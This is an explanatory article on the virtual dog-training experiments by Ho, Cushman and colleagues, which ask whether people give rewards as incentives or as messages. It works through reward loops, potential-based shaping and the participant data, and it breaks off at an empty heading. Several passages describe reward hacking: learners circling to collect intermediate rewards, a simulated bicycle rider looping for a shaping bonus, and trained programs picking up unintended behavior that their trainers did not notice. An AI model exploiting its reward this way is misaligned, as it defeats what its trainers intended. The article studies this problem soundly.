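# Do people use rewards to reinforce behavior or to communicate what they want? The virtual dog-training experiments

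## Two ways to understand a reward

Evaluative feedback is a reward or punishment that a teacher gives in response to something a learner did. Parents, bosses and dog trainers all use it. Suppose an owner wants her dog, Fido, to come into the house along the garden path without trampling the flowerbeds, and she gives him a biscuit for each step he takes toward the door. Fido might conclude "this earns biscuits" or "this is the right way". The difference hardly matters yet, since either conclusion will probably lead him to take another step toward the house.

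Fido comes from Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, the main publication on a series of experiments in which people trained virtual dogs. The experimenters wanted to know which of the two conclusions Fido's owner expects him to draw. Under the hypothesis they call *evaluative feedback as reinforcement*, she uses biscuits as incentives. She expects Fido to collect as many as he can, so she has to give them out in a way that gets him the most biscuits for doing what she wants. Under the other hypothesis, *evaluative feedback as communication*, she uses biscuits to mark steps as correct, and she expects Fido to work out from them what she is trying to teach him.

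The earlier paper *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) applies the same contrast to Eve, a four-year-old whose parents give her stickers when she first uses the toilet. The parents may reason that Eve loves stickers and will use the toilet again to get more. Or they may reason that Eve knows stickers are given for a reason, so she will realize that the toilet is where she is supposed to go.

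Both hypotheses are about what a teacher expects the learner to do with rewards, and the teacher may be mistaken. A dog might only want biscuits, even if its owner believes she is using them to tell it what she wants. So the large literature showing that animals and people learn from reward does not settle how people teach with it.

Everyday observation does not settle whether people use rewards to reinforce behavior or to communicate. If the lesson is a single action, such as pressing a lever once, a teacher would reward it for either purpose. The kind of reward is also a poor guide, because praise is pleasant to receive and a biscuit can tell a dog that he got it right. Ho and colleagues also concede that the two uses can mix. A treat can stand for "correct" partly because it is enjoyable. If rewards were arbitrary signs, a teacher could just as well use treats for "wrong" and shocks for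 "right", which nobody expects to work.

The two ways of understanding a reward can lead to different behavior once the rewards stop. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Allen, whose mentor praises him for short, clear sentences that he does not care for at first. After Allen graduates, the mentor no longer reads his work. A writer who only wanted praise would drift back to his old style, but Allen keeps writing clear sentences because he has come to like them. The example shows how Allen took the praise, but not how the mentor meant it. To find out what a teacher intends, an experimenter needs a task in which reinforcing behavior and communicating call for different rewards. Describing such a task requires some vocabulary from reinforcement learning.

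### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent (an animal, a person or a program) can learn from experience which actions bring the most reward. Computer scientists developed its mathematics, and psychologists now use it widely to model human and animal learning.

A *state* is the learner's situation, which for Fido is the patch of yard he is standing on. An *action* is something he can do there, such as walking one patch up, down, left or right. A *policy* specifies which action the learner takes in each state, including states Fido should never be in, such as standing in the flowerbed. Under the *target policy*, which the teacher wants Fido to learn, he follows the path, enters the house, and leaves the flowerbed if he is in it. After each action the teacher gives feedback, which Ho and colleagues represent as a number between −1 and +1.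 In their illustration, moderate praise is +0.5 and an electric shock is −1.

A reinforcement learner tries to maximize *cumulative reward*, the total it can expect over time, rather than just taking the largest reward available at each moment. *Social is special* gives the example of opening a jar of honey, which is not pleasurable in itself but leads to honey, so a learner comes to value opening the jar. Value in this sense is a prediction of future rewards, as distinct from the reward an experience gives in itself.

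How much the later rewards count depends on the *discount factor*, written γ (gamma), a number from 0 to 1. The learner multiplies a reward one step away by γ, a reward two steps away by γ², and so on:

total = (reward now) + γ × (next reward) + γ² × (the one after) + …

Three biscuits, each worth 1 and given one per step, add up to 3 if the discount factor γ is 1. With γ = 0.9 the total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, and with γ = 0.5 it is 1.75. With γ = 0 the total is 1, because only the first biscuit counts. A learner with γ at or near 0 is short-sighted, giving little or no weight to rewards after the next one.

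Each hypothesis corresponds to a kind of learner that a teacher might have in mind. A *reward-maximizing learner* uses the teacher's feedback as the rewards in the sum above and looks for the policy with the largest total, either by trial and error or by planning ahead. An *action-signaling learner* treats feedback as evidence of which policy the teacher is trying to teach. It starts with a range of possible policies and works out how likely her feedback would be under each. A biscuit for stepping up from the bottom corner makes every policy that goes up from there more probable and those that go right less probable. The learner then takes the action that is most probably correct. It never adds the biscuits together, and once it is confident about a step, it learns very little from another biscuit for that step.

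This second learner is assumed to want to do what the teacher wants. A dog could understand the message and still prefer the flowerbed. Ho and colleagues include this motivation in their account, in which teachers expect the learner to want to perform correct actions and avoid incorrect ones.

The same 2015 paper explains why a short-sighted learner can't be used to tell the hypotheses apart. If γ is 0, the value of an action is just the feedback that follows it, so the reward maximizer and the signal reader both pick the action that gets the best feedback. They can behave differently only if the reward maximizer takes future feedback into account and the task has several steps, so that a learner can gain more reward by returning to places where it has already been rewarded.

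### Where the two ideas come from

The reinforcement hypothesis has more than a century of research on animal learning behind it. In 1898 the psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed what became known as the law of effect: an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response in the same situation if satisfaction follows it, and less likely if discomfort does. B. F. Skinner and other behaviorists developed this idea into the study of operant conditioning, in which reinforcement and punishment change how often an animal does something voluntarily. Thorndike's learner was more mechanical than the reward maximizer described above. As Hearst explains, satisfaction stamped in a bond between a situation and a response, without leading the animal to expect anything. Modern reinforcement learners do make predictions, but consequences still drive their behavior, as they did for Thorndike's animals. If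 learning works this way, it is easy to see teaching as supplying whatever consequences will produce the behavior the teacher wants.

In the 1950s and 1960s, many psychologists applied the principles of conditioning to the way parents bring up children. Ho's 2015 master's thesis, *Teaching Agents with Evaluative Feedback*, gives two reasons to think that ordinary people would teach this way without having read any psychology. First, people seek pleasure and avoid pain themselves, so they may assume that whoever they are training does too. Second, people are good at predicting what others will do from what those others believe and want, which is most of what one needs to design an incentive.

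The idea has a mixed record. *Social is special* reports that researchers on child development had some success in reinforcing behavior such as altruism, but the field eventually turned to other explanations of social learning, such as observation and instruction. Biologists expected to find animals often rewarding and punishing one another, but found surprisingly few cases. Ho and colleagues take this as a sign that rewards from another person work differently from rewards from the environment. This is weak evidence on its own, because research programs fade for many reasons, but it makes the alternative worth testing.

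That alternative draws on research into teaching and into *theory of mind*, the ability to reason about what others believe, want and intend. People learn more from an example when they know that somebody chose it for them. The thesis compares a child who happens across a picture of a zebra with one whose teacher hands her the picture and says that it is a zebra. The child with the teacher has better grounds for concluding that stripes are what make a zebra, since a helpful teacher would not choose a striped animal as her example unless zebras were typically striped. Teachers seem to choose examples with such inferences in mind. *Exploring Teaching with Evaluative Feedback* (Sarin and Cushman, 2023) describes a study by Patrick Shafto and colleagues in which people had to convey the boundary of a rectangle by showing a learner individual points. They chose informative points, such as two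 inside the rectangle at opposite ends, rather than random ones.

Most of this work is about examples and demonstrations, where the teacher acts first. With rewards and punishments, the learner acts first and the teacher responds. Sarin and Cushman compare this to the children's game in which one player looks for a hidden object while another calls "hot" or "cold". The searcher uses the calls to find the object and doesn't try to collect as many "hots" as possible. Studies of punishment contain hints that people also punish to communicate. People who punish someone for wronging them report being satisfied only if the offender shows that he has understood the punishment as a message. But revenge differs from dog training, and these findings could not show what a teacher does over a lesson of many steps.

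### The experiments and their publication

Mark Ho, the computer scientist Michael Littman and the cognitive scientist Joseph Austerweil, all then at Brown University, tested the two hypotheses directly with Fiery Cushman, a psychologist at Harvard. They chose virtual dogs as the learners because most people know dogs better than robots but are unlikely to expect a dog to think in as sophisticated a way as a child. This makes the test fairly demanding for the communication hypothesis, because if people use rewards as messages even with a dog, the result is harder to attribute to the learner's unusual intelligence.

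The experiments were reported in overlapping publications. The 2015 conference paper, in the proceedings of the Cognitive Science Society, reports two experiments with 39 and 37 participants. Ho's thesis of the same year, which Littman advised, covers the same two, adds a third with 41 participants, and describes two early studies in which the dogs actually learned from the feedback. The 2017 paper in *Cognition*, written with the computer scientist James MacGlashan, is mostly theory. In the 2019 article in the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General*, Ho and colleagues reanalyze the data from those three experiments and add four studies. One, with 80 participants, varies the type of reward and punishment on offer. In the other three, with 180 participants each, the learners respond to feedback.

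The 2015 and 2019 publications describe the same participants in the first three experiments, so their agreement about those experiments does not count as replication. The independent support comes from the added studies. The "action-feedback" learner in the 2015 texts is the same as the "action-signaling" learner in 2019.

Most participants gave rewards that a reward-maximizing learner could exploit by walking in circles instead of going into the house. Participants could teach the whole task to learners that treated rewards as signals about which actions were correct, but they often failed to teach it to reward-maximizing learners.

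This matters to anyone who trains a machine on human approval, because the designer has to decide how the machine should interpret that approval. If the program treats each "good" as something to accumulate, but the person meant "yes, that step was right", the program can follow the rewards faithfully and still do something the person never wanted. *Social is special* describes earlier attempts to let people train reinforcement learning programs by reward and punishment as spectacularly disappointing. The programs often unlearned what they had first been taught, or picked up unintended behavior that their trainers didn't notice.

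A related problem arises when the approval ends, as it did for Allen. *Value Internalization* (2024) studied simulated learners in navigation tasks. When the social rewards stopped, a standard reinforcement learner unlearned its goal-directed behavior. The paper proposes that the learner build its own model of the caregiver's rewards, which it can keep using when the caregiver is gone.

Participants in the 2019 article trained virtual dogs and, in one experiment, a virtual child. The instructions didn't tell them they were training a robot or an artificial intelligence. Ho and colleagues still consider the results relevant to machine learning because they expect people to use their ordinary teaching habits when they train machines. That seems likely, but people may well reward a program differently from a dog, and only experiments with programs can show whether they do.

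## How the same rewards can teach one learner and mislead another

Ho and colleagues turned Fido's yard into a grid of nine tiles. The dog starts at the bottom left and has to get to the house at the top right. Four tiles toward the bottom right are garden, and the rest form a path up the left side and along the top:

| path | path | **house** |
|---|---|---|
| path | garden | garden |
| **start** | garden | garden |

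Fido can walk one tile up, down, left or right within the grid. The target route is up, up, right, right, and the lesson ends when he enters the house. The first three steps are *intermediate actions*, which are correct but don't end the lesson. Six routes lead from the start to the house in four steps, but five of them cross the garden, so Fido needs the teacher's feedback to find the right one. She responds to each step with a shock (valued at −1), scolding (−0.5), nothing (0), praise (0.5) or a treat (1).

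This is the Path-Following task, which the 2015 publications call the Garden-Path task. On this small grid, the same rewards can teach an action-signaling learner to go home and a reward-maximizing learner to walk in circles.

### The two learners as equations

The equations below describe learners. Ho and colleagues wanted to know what each kind of learner would do with the feedback that people gave in the experiments. They say explicitly that they were not modeling the people themselves, who were the teachers.

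For the reward-maximizing learner, the value Q of taking action a in state s is

Q(s, a) = f + max over π of E[γf₁ + γ²f₂ + γ³f₃ + …]

Here f is the feedback for the action, and f₁, f₂ and so on are the feedback for the steps after it. E is the expected total, and "max over π" means the learner assumes it will follow the most rewarding policy from then on. In each state, the learner takes the action with the highest Q. It ends up with the same policy in the long run whether it learns by trial and error or by planning.

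The action-signaling learner reasons about π*, the target policy in the teacher's head, using Bayes' rule:

P(π* | history) ∝ P(π*) × P(f₀ | s₀, a₀, π*) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π*) × …

The first term on the right, the *prior*, is the probability the learner assigns to a policy before the lesson begins. Each further term, a *likelihood*, is how probable a piece of feedback would be if that policy were the target. The learner multiplies these terms together for every possible policy. Then, in each state, it adds up the probabilities of the policies that recommend each action and takes the action with the largest sum.

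In the simplest version, all policies start out equally probable. A policy picks one action for each of the eight tiles outside the house. Three of those tiles are corners with two possible actions, four are edge tiles with three, and the center tile has four, so there are 2³ × 3⁴ × 4 = 2,592 policies on this grid.

That leaves the likelihood. Ho and colleagues use an S-shaped (sigmoid) curve, and in the experiments with responsive learners they set its slope to 2:

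P(f | the action is correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2f))

P(f | the action is wrong) = 1 / (1 + e^(2f))

The ratio of the two simplifies to e^(2f), and feedback f multiplies the learner's odds that an action is correct by this ratio. Praise multiplies the odds by e (about 2.7), a treat multiplies them by e² (about 7.4), and scolding divides them by e. If the teacher does nothing, the odds don't change.

On the start tile, for instance, Fido can only go up or right, and the odds of going up start at 1 to 1. If the teacher praises a step up, those odds rise to 2.7 to 1, a probability of 73%. Praising it a second time raises the probability to 88%, the same as a single treat would have, and a third time raises it to 95%. The praise doesn't make any other tile more attractive.

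The idea behind this learner predates the dog experiments. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014), a group that included Littman, had designed two algorithms that treat human feedback as a form of discrete communication. How those algorithms interpret a reward depends on both the behavior the trainer wants and the trainer's habits, since some people also convey something by giving no feedback. In his thesis, Ho used a stricter likelihood, under which a teacher never rewards a wrong action or punishes a right one. Praise and a treat then mean the same thing, and a teacher who rewards two different steps from one tile contradicts herself, which rules out every policy. The sigmoid allows for such mistakes. Ho and colleagues report similar results with other curves in simulations and pilot studies, so the choice of curve seems to matter little.

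### A loop that pays

Suppose a teacher praises Fido for every right step, scolds him for every wrong one, and gives him a treat for entering the house. Stepping out of the garden onto the path counts as right, since that is what he should do if he is in the garden. This seems a sensible way to teach. The figures in this example come from a new calculation with the two equations, not from the 2019 article.

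A signal reader that has seen the teacher's response to each possible step once will go home. It gives the correct action a probability of 88% on the start tile, 79% on the next, 88% in the top left corner and 91% beside the house. On the center garden tile it can't decide between going up and going left, because both lead out of the garden and both earned praise. The target route doesn't cross that tile, however.

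For the reward maximizer, take a discount factor γ of 0.9. The target route earns three rounds of praise and a treat:

0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.81 × 0.5 + 0.729 × 1 ≈ 2.08

The alternative is to step up once and then go round four tiles forever: up to the corner, right along the top, down into the garden, and left back onto the path. One circuit earns praise, praise, a scolding and praise again. With discounting it is worth

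0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.81 × 0.5 + 0.729 × 0.5 ≈ 0.91

Each circuit starts four steps later than the last, so it is worth 0.9⁴ (about 0.66) times as much. All the circuits together are worth 0.91 / (1 − 0.9⁴), or about 2.64. Fido gets 0.5 for his first step up and begins circling one step later, so the whole plan is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.64, or about 2.88. This is more than 2.08, so a reward-maximizing Fido will never go in.

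On the tile beside the house, the dog can take the treat, which is worth 1. That is the largest single reward, but taking it ends the lesson. He can instead turn back down into the garden. He is scolded for this, but the praise that follows makes turning back worth about 2.09.

If Fido is less patient, he goes home instead of repeating the loop. With γ = 0.5, the target route is worth 1.00 and the loop 0.87. With these rewards, the two are worth the same when γ is about 0.83.

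The loop can also earn Fido more than the direct route when his time is limited. Suppose he values later rewards in full (γ = 1) but knows that he has only eight steps. He can go round once and still get home by walking up, up, right, down, left, up, right, right. That earns 3.5, against 2.5 for the direct route. A dog who takes this detour ends every lesson in the house, but walks through the flowerbed each time. Ho and colleagues point out the same detour in a footnote.

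| Learner | Straight home | With the loop |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.5, no time limit | 1.00 | 0.87 (circling forever) |
| γ = 0.9, no time limit | 2.08 | 2.88 (circling forever) |
| γ = 1, eight steps | 2.5 | 3.5 (one circuit, then home) |

### The theorem and its conditions

A loop like this is a *positive reward cycle*, which Ho and colleagues define in an appendix. The learner must return to its starting state, depart from the target policy at least once, and collect more total reward than it would by following the target policy from that state. The total includes the teacher's feedback and anything the learner likes or dislikes independently of the teacher. It covers all rewards within the learner's horizon (the number of steps it looks ahead) and discounts later ones.

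They then prove that if a teacher's feedback is fixed and contains a positive reward cycle, she cannot teach the target policy to a reward-maximizing learner. Such a learner, by definition, settles on a policy that collects as much reward as possible from every state. If a cycle exists, the target policy collects less than the maximum from at least one state, so the learner settles on a different policy.

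The theorem is not a deep result, because the definition already requires the loop to beat the target policy. It mainly clarifies what one has to know before calling a pattern of feedback a trap.

It matters whether the teacher keeps her feedback fixed. She might praise every step at first and stop once the dog has learned, or she might see him circling and change her approach. The formal proof covers only fixed feedback, although Ho and colleagues say that the extension to changing feedback is conceptually similar. The learner's discount factor and horizon also matter, as the example showed.

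The learner's own motives can also determine whether the rewards teach or mislead it. Fido might dislike unnecessary walking or love the flowerbed. Ho and colleagues assume such motives are negligible, but in the worked example they would not have to be very strong to change the outcome. With γ = 0.9, a dislike of walking worth about 0.12 per step, a quarter of the value of praise, would be enough for Fido to go home.

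The theorem implies only that the learner won't end up with the target policy, not that it will circle forever. Avoiding cycles doesn't guarantee success either, since a teacher who never gives feedback creates no cycles but also teaches the learner nothing.

The same group uses a looser definition in the main text of the 2019 article and in the 2015 conference paper, where a positive cycle is any loop whose discounted feedback adds up to more than zero. Many harmless loops meet this definition. With γ = 0.5, one circuit of the four-tile loop is worth 0.69, but Fido still does better by going home. With γ = 0.9, a dog who steps up from the start and then straight back down gains 0.5 from praise and loses only 0.45 from the scolding, because the scolding comes later. This loop is positive by only 0.05, and repeating it forever would give him about 0.26, when he could have had 2.08.

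For a very patient learner with no deadline, the two definitions are equivalent, because even a small gain, repeated often enough, will exceed any reward from the target route. The looser definition therefore identifies loops that would trap an extremely patient dog. Whether they would trap an ordinary dog depends on its patience and the size of the reward from the target route.

### How a teacher can remove a loop

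Fido's owner could reward him less along the way. She could give him nothing until he reached the house, but a smaller cut is enough. In the worked example with γ = 0.9, the loop is no longer better for Fido than going home once she cuts the reward for each right step (including the step out of the garden) from 0.5 to just under 0.35, with the treat and the scoldings unchanged. For a fully patient dog, the reward would have to fall to about 0.17, because the three small rewards in each loop must then add up to no more than the penalty from one scolding.

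She could also punish him more. With γ = 0.9, the punishment for stepping into the garden would have to rise from 0.5 to about 0.88, which is close to a shock. For a fully patient dog it would have to reach 1.5, but the scale stops at 1, so punishment alone can't eliminate this loop for every learner. She would also have to withhold some praise, for instance when he leaves the flowerbed. A shock would then exactly cancel the two remaining rounds of praise.

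Reducing the rewards for intermediate steps is therefore the more dependable remedy, and the one Ho and colleagues emphasize. They add that a dog that has learned the task makes no more mistakes, so the trainer has nothing left to punish. For this reason, they consider intermediate rewards the main concern in lessons that last several days.

Rewards can also mark progress at every step without creating a loop that earns more than going home. Designers of learning programs have long wanted to do this, because a program that receives no reward until it reaches the goal may take a very long time to find it. The obvious solution, a bonus for getting closer, can backfire in the way described above. In a well-known early case, the rider of a simulated bicycle learned to circle and collect the bonus. In a 1999 paper, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out which bonuses avoid this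 problem. Ho and colleagues took the idea of a positive reward cycle from that paper.

Their solution is *potential-based shaping*. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is higher the closer the state is to the goal. The bonus for moving from s to the next state s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With γ = 1 this is the change in potential. Suppose the house has a potential of 0, the tile beside it −0.25, the top left corner −0.5, the tile below that −0.75, and the start and the center garden tile −1 each. Every step forward along the path then earns Fido 0.25, and every step back loses him 0.25. Going round the four-tile loop, he earns 0.25 for going up and 0.25 for going right, loses 0.75 when he steps into the garden, and earns 0.25 when he leaves it. The total is zero because he ends at the same potential he started from.

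When the bonuses along a route are added up, with later ones discounted, the potentials of all the states in between cancel out, leaving γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state), where T is the number of steps. For a loop of L steps this comes to (γᴸ − 1)Φ(s₀), which need not be zero. With γ = 0.9 and the potentials above, one circuit starting from the tile above the start is worth about 0.26, so it is a positive cycle by the looser definition. But a dog who circles forever from that tile collects 0.75 in bonuses, the same as a dog who goes straight home. Since circling gains him nothing extra, any further reward for entering the house will bring him in. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) makes the same point in general terms, that no policy can raise its total by looping, even though a loop can generate some bonus.

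Bahrpeyma restates the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell: adding a potential-based bonus to a task never changes which policies are best. They also proved a converse, that no other kind of bonus is sure to be safe for someone who knows nothing about how the environment works or what it rewards. Later work added a condition for tasks that end, and setting the final state's potential to zero satisfies it. Fido's owner knows her own yard, so she can get by with the cruder remedies, but she can't count on the result if she praises progress and ignores backtracking.

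A bonus for getting closer to a goal can keep a program from learning to reach it if moving away carries no penalty. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained a standard reinforcement learning program to cross two kinds of nine-by-nine grid, one divided by a wall and the other by a line of lava, each with a single opening. With this kind of bonus, none of 20 runs learned the task. When the program took its top-ranked action at every step, it went in loops in almost every episode. It collected at least 11 bonus points in an episode that ran out of time, compared with 2 to 2.5 for programs given the same distance information in potential-based form. Of the 20 runs with the potential-based bonus, 17 learned the task at least partly.

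The 1999 theorem is about which policies are best, and a program can still fail to find them even when its rewards are potential-based. In another condition, where the program could see less of the grid and its potential reflected the shortest route round the wall, 3 of 10 runs got stuck in loops and never learned. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested one explanation, but it failed, and the cause is still unknown.

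### What a loop can reveal about the teacher

Loops help an experimenter tell the two kinds of teacher apart, because a teacher who uses rewards as incentives has a reason to avoid them and a teacher who uses rewards as messages does not. A one-step lesson, such as pressing a lever, can't separate the hypotheses because every term with γ drops out of the equations. That leaves Q equal to f, so both learners pick the action with the best feedback. Repeating the lesson doesn't help if each choice has no effect on later options, because the future then adds the same amount to the value of every action.

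Even on the grid, some feedback teaches both learners and some teaches only the reward maximizer. Ho and colleagues give an example of the second kind, in which a teacher rewards only the step into the house and punishes only steps into the garden. A reward maximizer can learn the route from this feedback, because the treat at the end makes each step toward it worthwhile. The signal reader learns to keep out of the garden but not which way to walk along the path. In the top left corner, going on and turning back have both earned nothing, so by the equations above each has a probability of 50%. If the teacher also scolds the dog for walking backward, both learners can find the way.

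Finding a loop is therefore more informative about a teacher's intentions than finding none. A teacher who scolds every mistake and rewards the dog only for reaching the house may be designing incentives, or she may be marking errors and using silence to mean "carry on". Her feedback contains no loop in either case, so an experimenter would learn little about what she intended from the absence of loops.

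Feedback with a loop is more informative. A teacher using rewards to reinforce behavior would defeat her own purpose if she wanted a patient dog to go into the house but rewarded him more for staying outside. The same rewards make sense as messages. Most participants did give rewards with loops, but a teacher who thought her dog was short-sighted could also have given them as reinforcement, because the loop does no harm when the dog's patience is below the break-even point.

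## Feedback for single, isolated actions

To find the loops in a person's rewards, an experimenter has to know how that person would respond to every step a dog could take. In an ordinary lesson, the dog may walk straight home, and the experimenter then can't tell whether the teacher would have scolded it for turning back. That matters because every loop includes a step off the route home. In Experiment 1a, Ho and colleagues therefore showed each participant every possible step once.

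### Twenty-four dogs, one step each

The researchers recruited 40 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and excluded one because of a technical error. They asked participants to help train 24 dogs to follow the path to the house without entering the garden. Each dog would eventually have to do this on its own.

There were 24 dogs, one for each possible step between neighboring tiles on the nine-tile grid: two from each corner, three from each edge tile and four from the center. On each trial, a dog of a new color stood on a tile, turned, and walked onto a neighboring one. Participants were to imagine that they had put the dog on its starting tile. The order was random, except that no trial began on the tile where the previous one had ended, because that might have looked like one dog on a continuous walk.

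After each step, the participant set a slider with five marks: a mild but uncomfortable shock, "Bad dog", doing nothing, "Good dog!" and a few delicious treats. The slider started in the middle, and the instructions described rewards and punishments equally far from the middle as equally strong. On the scale from −1 to +1, 79% of responses were within 0.05 of a mark. Only 10.5% were within 0.05 of zero, so very few participants can have been withholding rewards until the dog reached the house.

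The 24 responses make up a complete table of one person's feedback. An experimenter can put this table into the equations for either kind of learner and see what that learner would learn from it. This assumes that each person gave feedback the same way throughout, but in Ho's thesis 46% of participants said they had changed how much they rewarded or punished during the task. Because the order was random, such changes should roughly average out across the group, though they could still create or hide a loop in an individual's table.

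### Loops in the feedback

Before analyzing the data, Ho and colleagues picked out one loop that a teacher who marks right and wrong steps would be likely to produce. It starts at the bottom left and goes up, up, right, down, down, left, passing through two garden tiles. A teacher who praises each right step and scolds each wrong one would give four rounds of praise and two scoldings, for a total of +1. Participants' responses to these six steps added up to +1.20 on average (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.61). Ho and colleagues report in their 2015 conference paper that the total was positive for 36 of the 39 participants.

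This loop has a positive total, but whether it is better than going home also depends on the discount factor γ. With the rewards from the earlier worked example and γ = 0.9, walking these six steps forever is worth 2.04, slightly less than the 2.08 for going straight in. At γ = 0.91, the loop is worth more. (These values, like the other break-even points in this section, are new calculations.) The average of 1.20 is undiscounted and depends on treating slider positions as exact amounts of reward.

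A simulation took into account that the dog could go home instead. For each participant's table, Ho and colleagues computed the reward-maximizing policy and checked whether a dog following it returned to a tile it had already visited. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the dog did so for 38 of the 39 tables. Because the policy is fixed, a dog that returns to a tile will repeat the same loop forever unless two actions are tied. At this discount factor, a reward 69 steps away still counts half as much as an immediate one, which is a long horizon for a dog four steps from home. Ho and colleagues report that the result held across a number of other discount factors. Like the six-step total, though, it depends on reading the slider as a scale of exact quantities.

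Ho and colleagues therefore also counted loops without using slider positions as quantities or assuming a discount factor. Three of the five loops they examined consist of stepping back and forth between neighboring path tiles, and these counted as positive if the participant had rewarded both steps. The other two pass through the garden. For these, they sorted each response into shock, scolding, praise or treat, and checked whether the participant had said that a dog would accept that mixture or a worse one. By this count, 36 of the 39 produced at least one positive loop, the same number as for the six-step total.

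Ho and colleagues say these people produced loops "knowingly" (the quotation marks are theirs). The word suits the garden loops better than the path loops, because the researchers considered participants' opinions about dogs only for the garden loops. They hardly needed those opinions for the path loops, since any dog that likes rewards gains from two rewarded steps. But participants gave their opinions only after they had finished training, so although the answers are evidence of what they believed about dogs, it's less clear that they had these beliefs in mind while moving the slider.

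### What participants thought a dog would accept

In the questions about dogs, participants considered eight sequences of punishment followed by reward. For each, they said whether a dog would prefer the sequence, prefer to receive neither punishment nor reward, or have no preference. The second column is the undiscounted sum of the slider values, and the others show how many of the 39 participants gave each answer.

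| Sequence | Slider total | Prefers nothing | No preference | Prefers the sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 scoldings, 2 praises | 0 | 7 | 7 | 25 |
| 2 scoldings, 3 praises | +0.5 | 7 | 0 | 32 |
| 2 scoldings, 4 praises | +1 | 3 | 1 | 35 |
| 2 scoldings, 1 treat | 0 | 10 | 4 | 25 |
| 1 shock, 1 treat | 0 | 16 | 7 | 16 |
| 1 shock, 2 treats | +1 | 10 | 2 | 27 |
| 1 shock, 2 praises | 0 | 20 | 3 | 16 |
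| 1 shock, 3 praises | +0.5 | 16 | 1 | 22 |

Two scoldings and four praises are what the six-step loop pays under the simple right-and-wrong scheme, and 35 participants thought a dog would take them. Ho uses this answer to estimate how patient participants thought dogs were. The scoldings come first, so the dog accepts only if

−0.5 − 0.5γ + 0.5γ² + 0.5γ³ + 0.5γ⁴ + 0.5γ⁵ > 0

This holds when γ is above about 0.79. On this reading, most participants believed that dogs care enough about future rewards that loops would be a problem.

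The estimate is less reliable than it looks, because 25 of the 39 participants said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by two praises to nothing. If praise and scolding are equally strong, no discount factor can make that sequence better than nothing, and even a perfectly patient dog would only be indifferent. These participants must have thought that praise does a dog more good than scolding does it harm, or perhaps that dogs enjoy any attention. Someone who believes this could expect even a fairly impatient dog to accept two scoldings for four praises.

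The threshold of 0.79 is also a little below the value, about 0.83, above which the four-tile loop in the worked example is worth more to the dog than going home. The questions compared each sequence with nothing, but the dog's real alternative was going into the house. A participant who thought dogs had a γ of 0.8 could therefore consistently say that a dog would accept the scoldings and also expect it to go inside for its treat.

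Participants seem to have considered a shock worse than its position on the slider implied. Twenty thought a dog would rather have nothing than a shock followed by two praises, and 16 still thought so with three praises. Adding up the numerical values of the feedback will therefore make some loops containing a shock look more attractive than participants would have judged them. The publications also differ on how balanced the ends of the scale were. Ho's thesis reports that 85% of participants thought a shock followed by a treat was at least as good as nothing, but the counts in the 2019 article come to 23 of 39, or 59%, and it isn't clear why the figures differ.

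These doubts don't affect the back-and-forth loops along the path, because the loops contain no punishment to weigh against the rewards. But the loops do require the teacher to reward a dog for walking away from the house.

### Teachers who reward the path itself

*Learning Something from Nothing* had earlier reported user studies in which people used a variety of "training strategies" to teach the same behavior, and some did not always respond to what the learner did. To look for such strategies, Ho and colleagues grouped their 39 participants by how similar their feedback was. They left out the two steps that start from the house and measured the distance between two people by adding up the differences between their responses to the other 22.

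The average pattern in one group of 15 people closely matched action signaling, with rewards for correct steps and punishments for wrong ones. Another group of 16 did what Ho and colleagues call *state training*, rewarding any step onto the path and punishing any step into the garden, whichever way the dog was heading. The other eight people fell into several smaller groups.

In the 2015 analysis of the same data, Ho and colleagues found groups of 17, 17 and 5. They used a different measure, Euclidean distance, which squares the differences and so gives more weight to a few large disagreements. Some people's membership evidently depends on how similarity is measured, but both analyses produced two main groups of about the same size. Only one participant, among the leftover five, gave feedback resembling that of a teacher designing incentives for a reward maximizer. This is good evidence that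 very few people had a patient reward maximizer in mind, but much weaker evidence for any particular account of what they were doing instead.

State training and action signaling call for the same response to most steps on this grid. They differ most clearly on the three backward steps along the path, which an action signaler punishes and a state trainer rewards. Under state training, a reward-maximizing dog can therefore collect praise on every step by pacing up and down the path. If each step onto the path earns 0.5 and entering the house earns 1, pacing forever earns 0.5 / (1 − γ). At γ = 0.9 that is 5, against 2.08 for going home. Pacing earns more whenever γ is above 0.5, so state training traps dogs that are much less patient than the ones action signaling traps. If each step onto the path also earns 1, a dog with any patience at all will stay outside.

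Ho and colleagues did not expect this pattern under either model. A teacher designing incentives should avoid rewarding backward steps because doing so creates loops, and a teacher marking correct actions should mark backward steps as wrong. State training also doesn't work well on the action-signaling learner. In the top left corner, where the teacher praises both going on and turning back, the learner gives each a probability of 50%. On the tile below, up and down are also tied, at 47% each. The learner will stay out of the garden but won't favor walking forward over walking back unless the teacher praises forward steps more strongly. Ho and colleagues call state training consistent with action signaling on this task, which seems too generous.

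The claim that people signal correct actions therefore describes about two in five of these participants. Roughly as many seem to have been signaling which places were permitted. That could still be communication, but the learner would have to understand feedback as being about where it is rather than what it did. Ho and colleagues suggest that state trainers may have been teaching "stay on the path" first, or may have expected a dog to recognize types of ground, so that praise on one path tile would tell it something about the others. Both learner models, in their simplest form, treat every tile separately. The wording of the task may also have contributed, since it told people to keep dogs on the path and out of the garden, which is what state training does.

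Misunderstanding of the task explains little of it. Before training began, participants described in their own words what the dogs had to learn, and 11 of the 16 state trainers mentioned going to the house.

Ho also found no relation between a participant's strategy and owning a dog or being a parent. People with more experience of dogs had slightly larger totals on the six-step loop (a correlation of 0.33), though one might expect them to be better at avoiding loops. Ho concludes that people innately tend to teach as if learners did not maximize rewards. That is a lot to infer from finding no difference among 39 people, only 10 of whom both owned a dog and belonged to one of the two large groups.

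### Physical rewards and words

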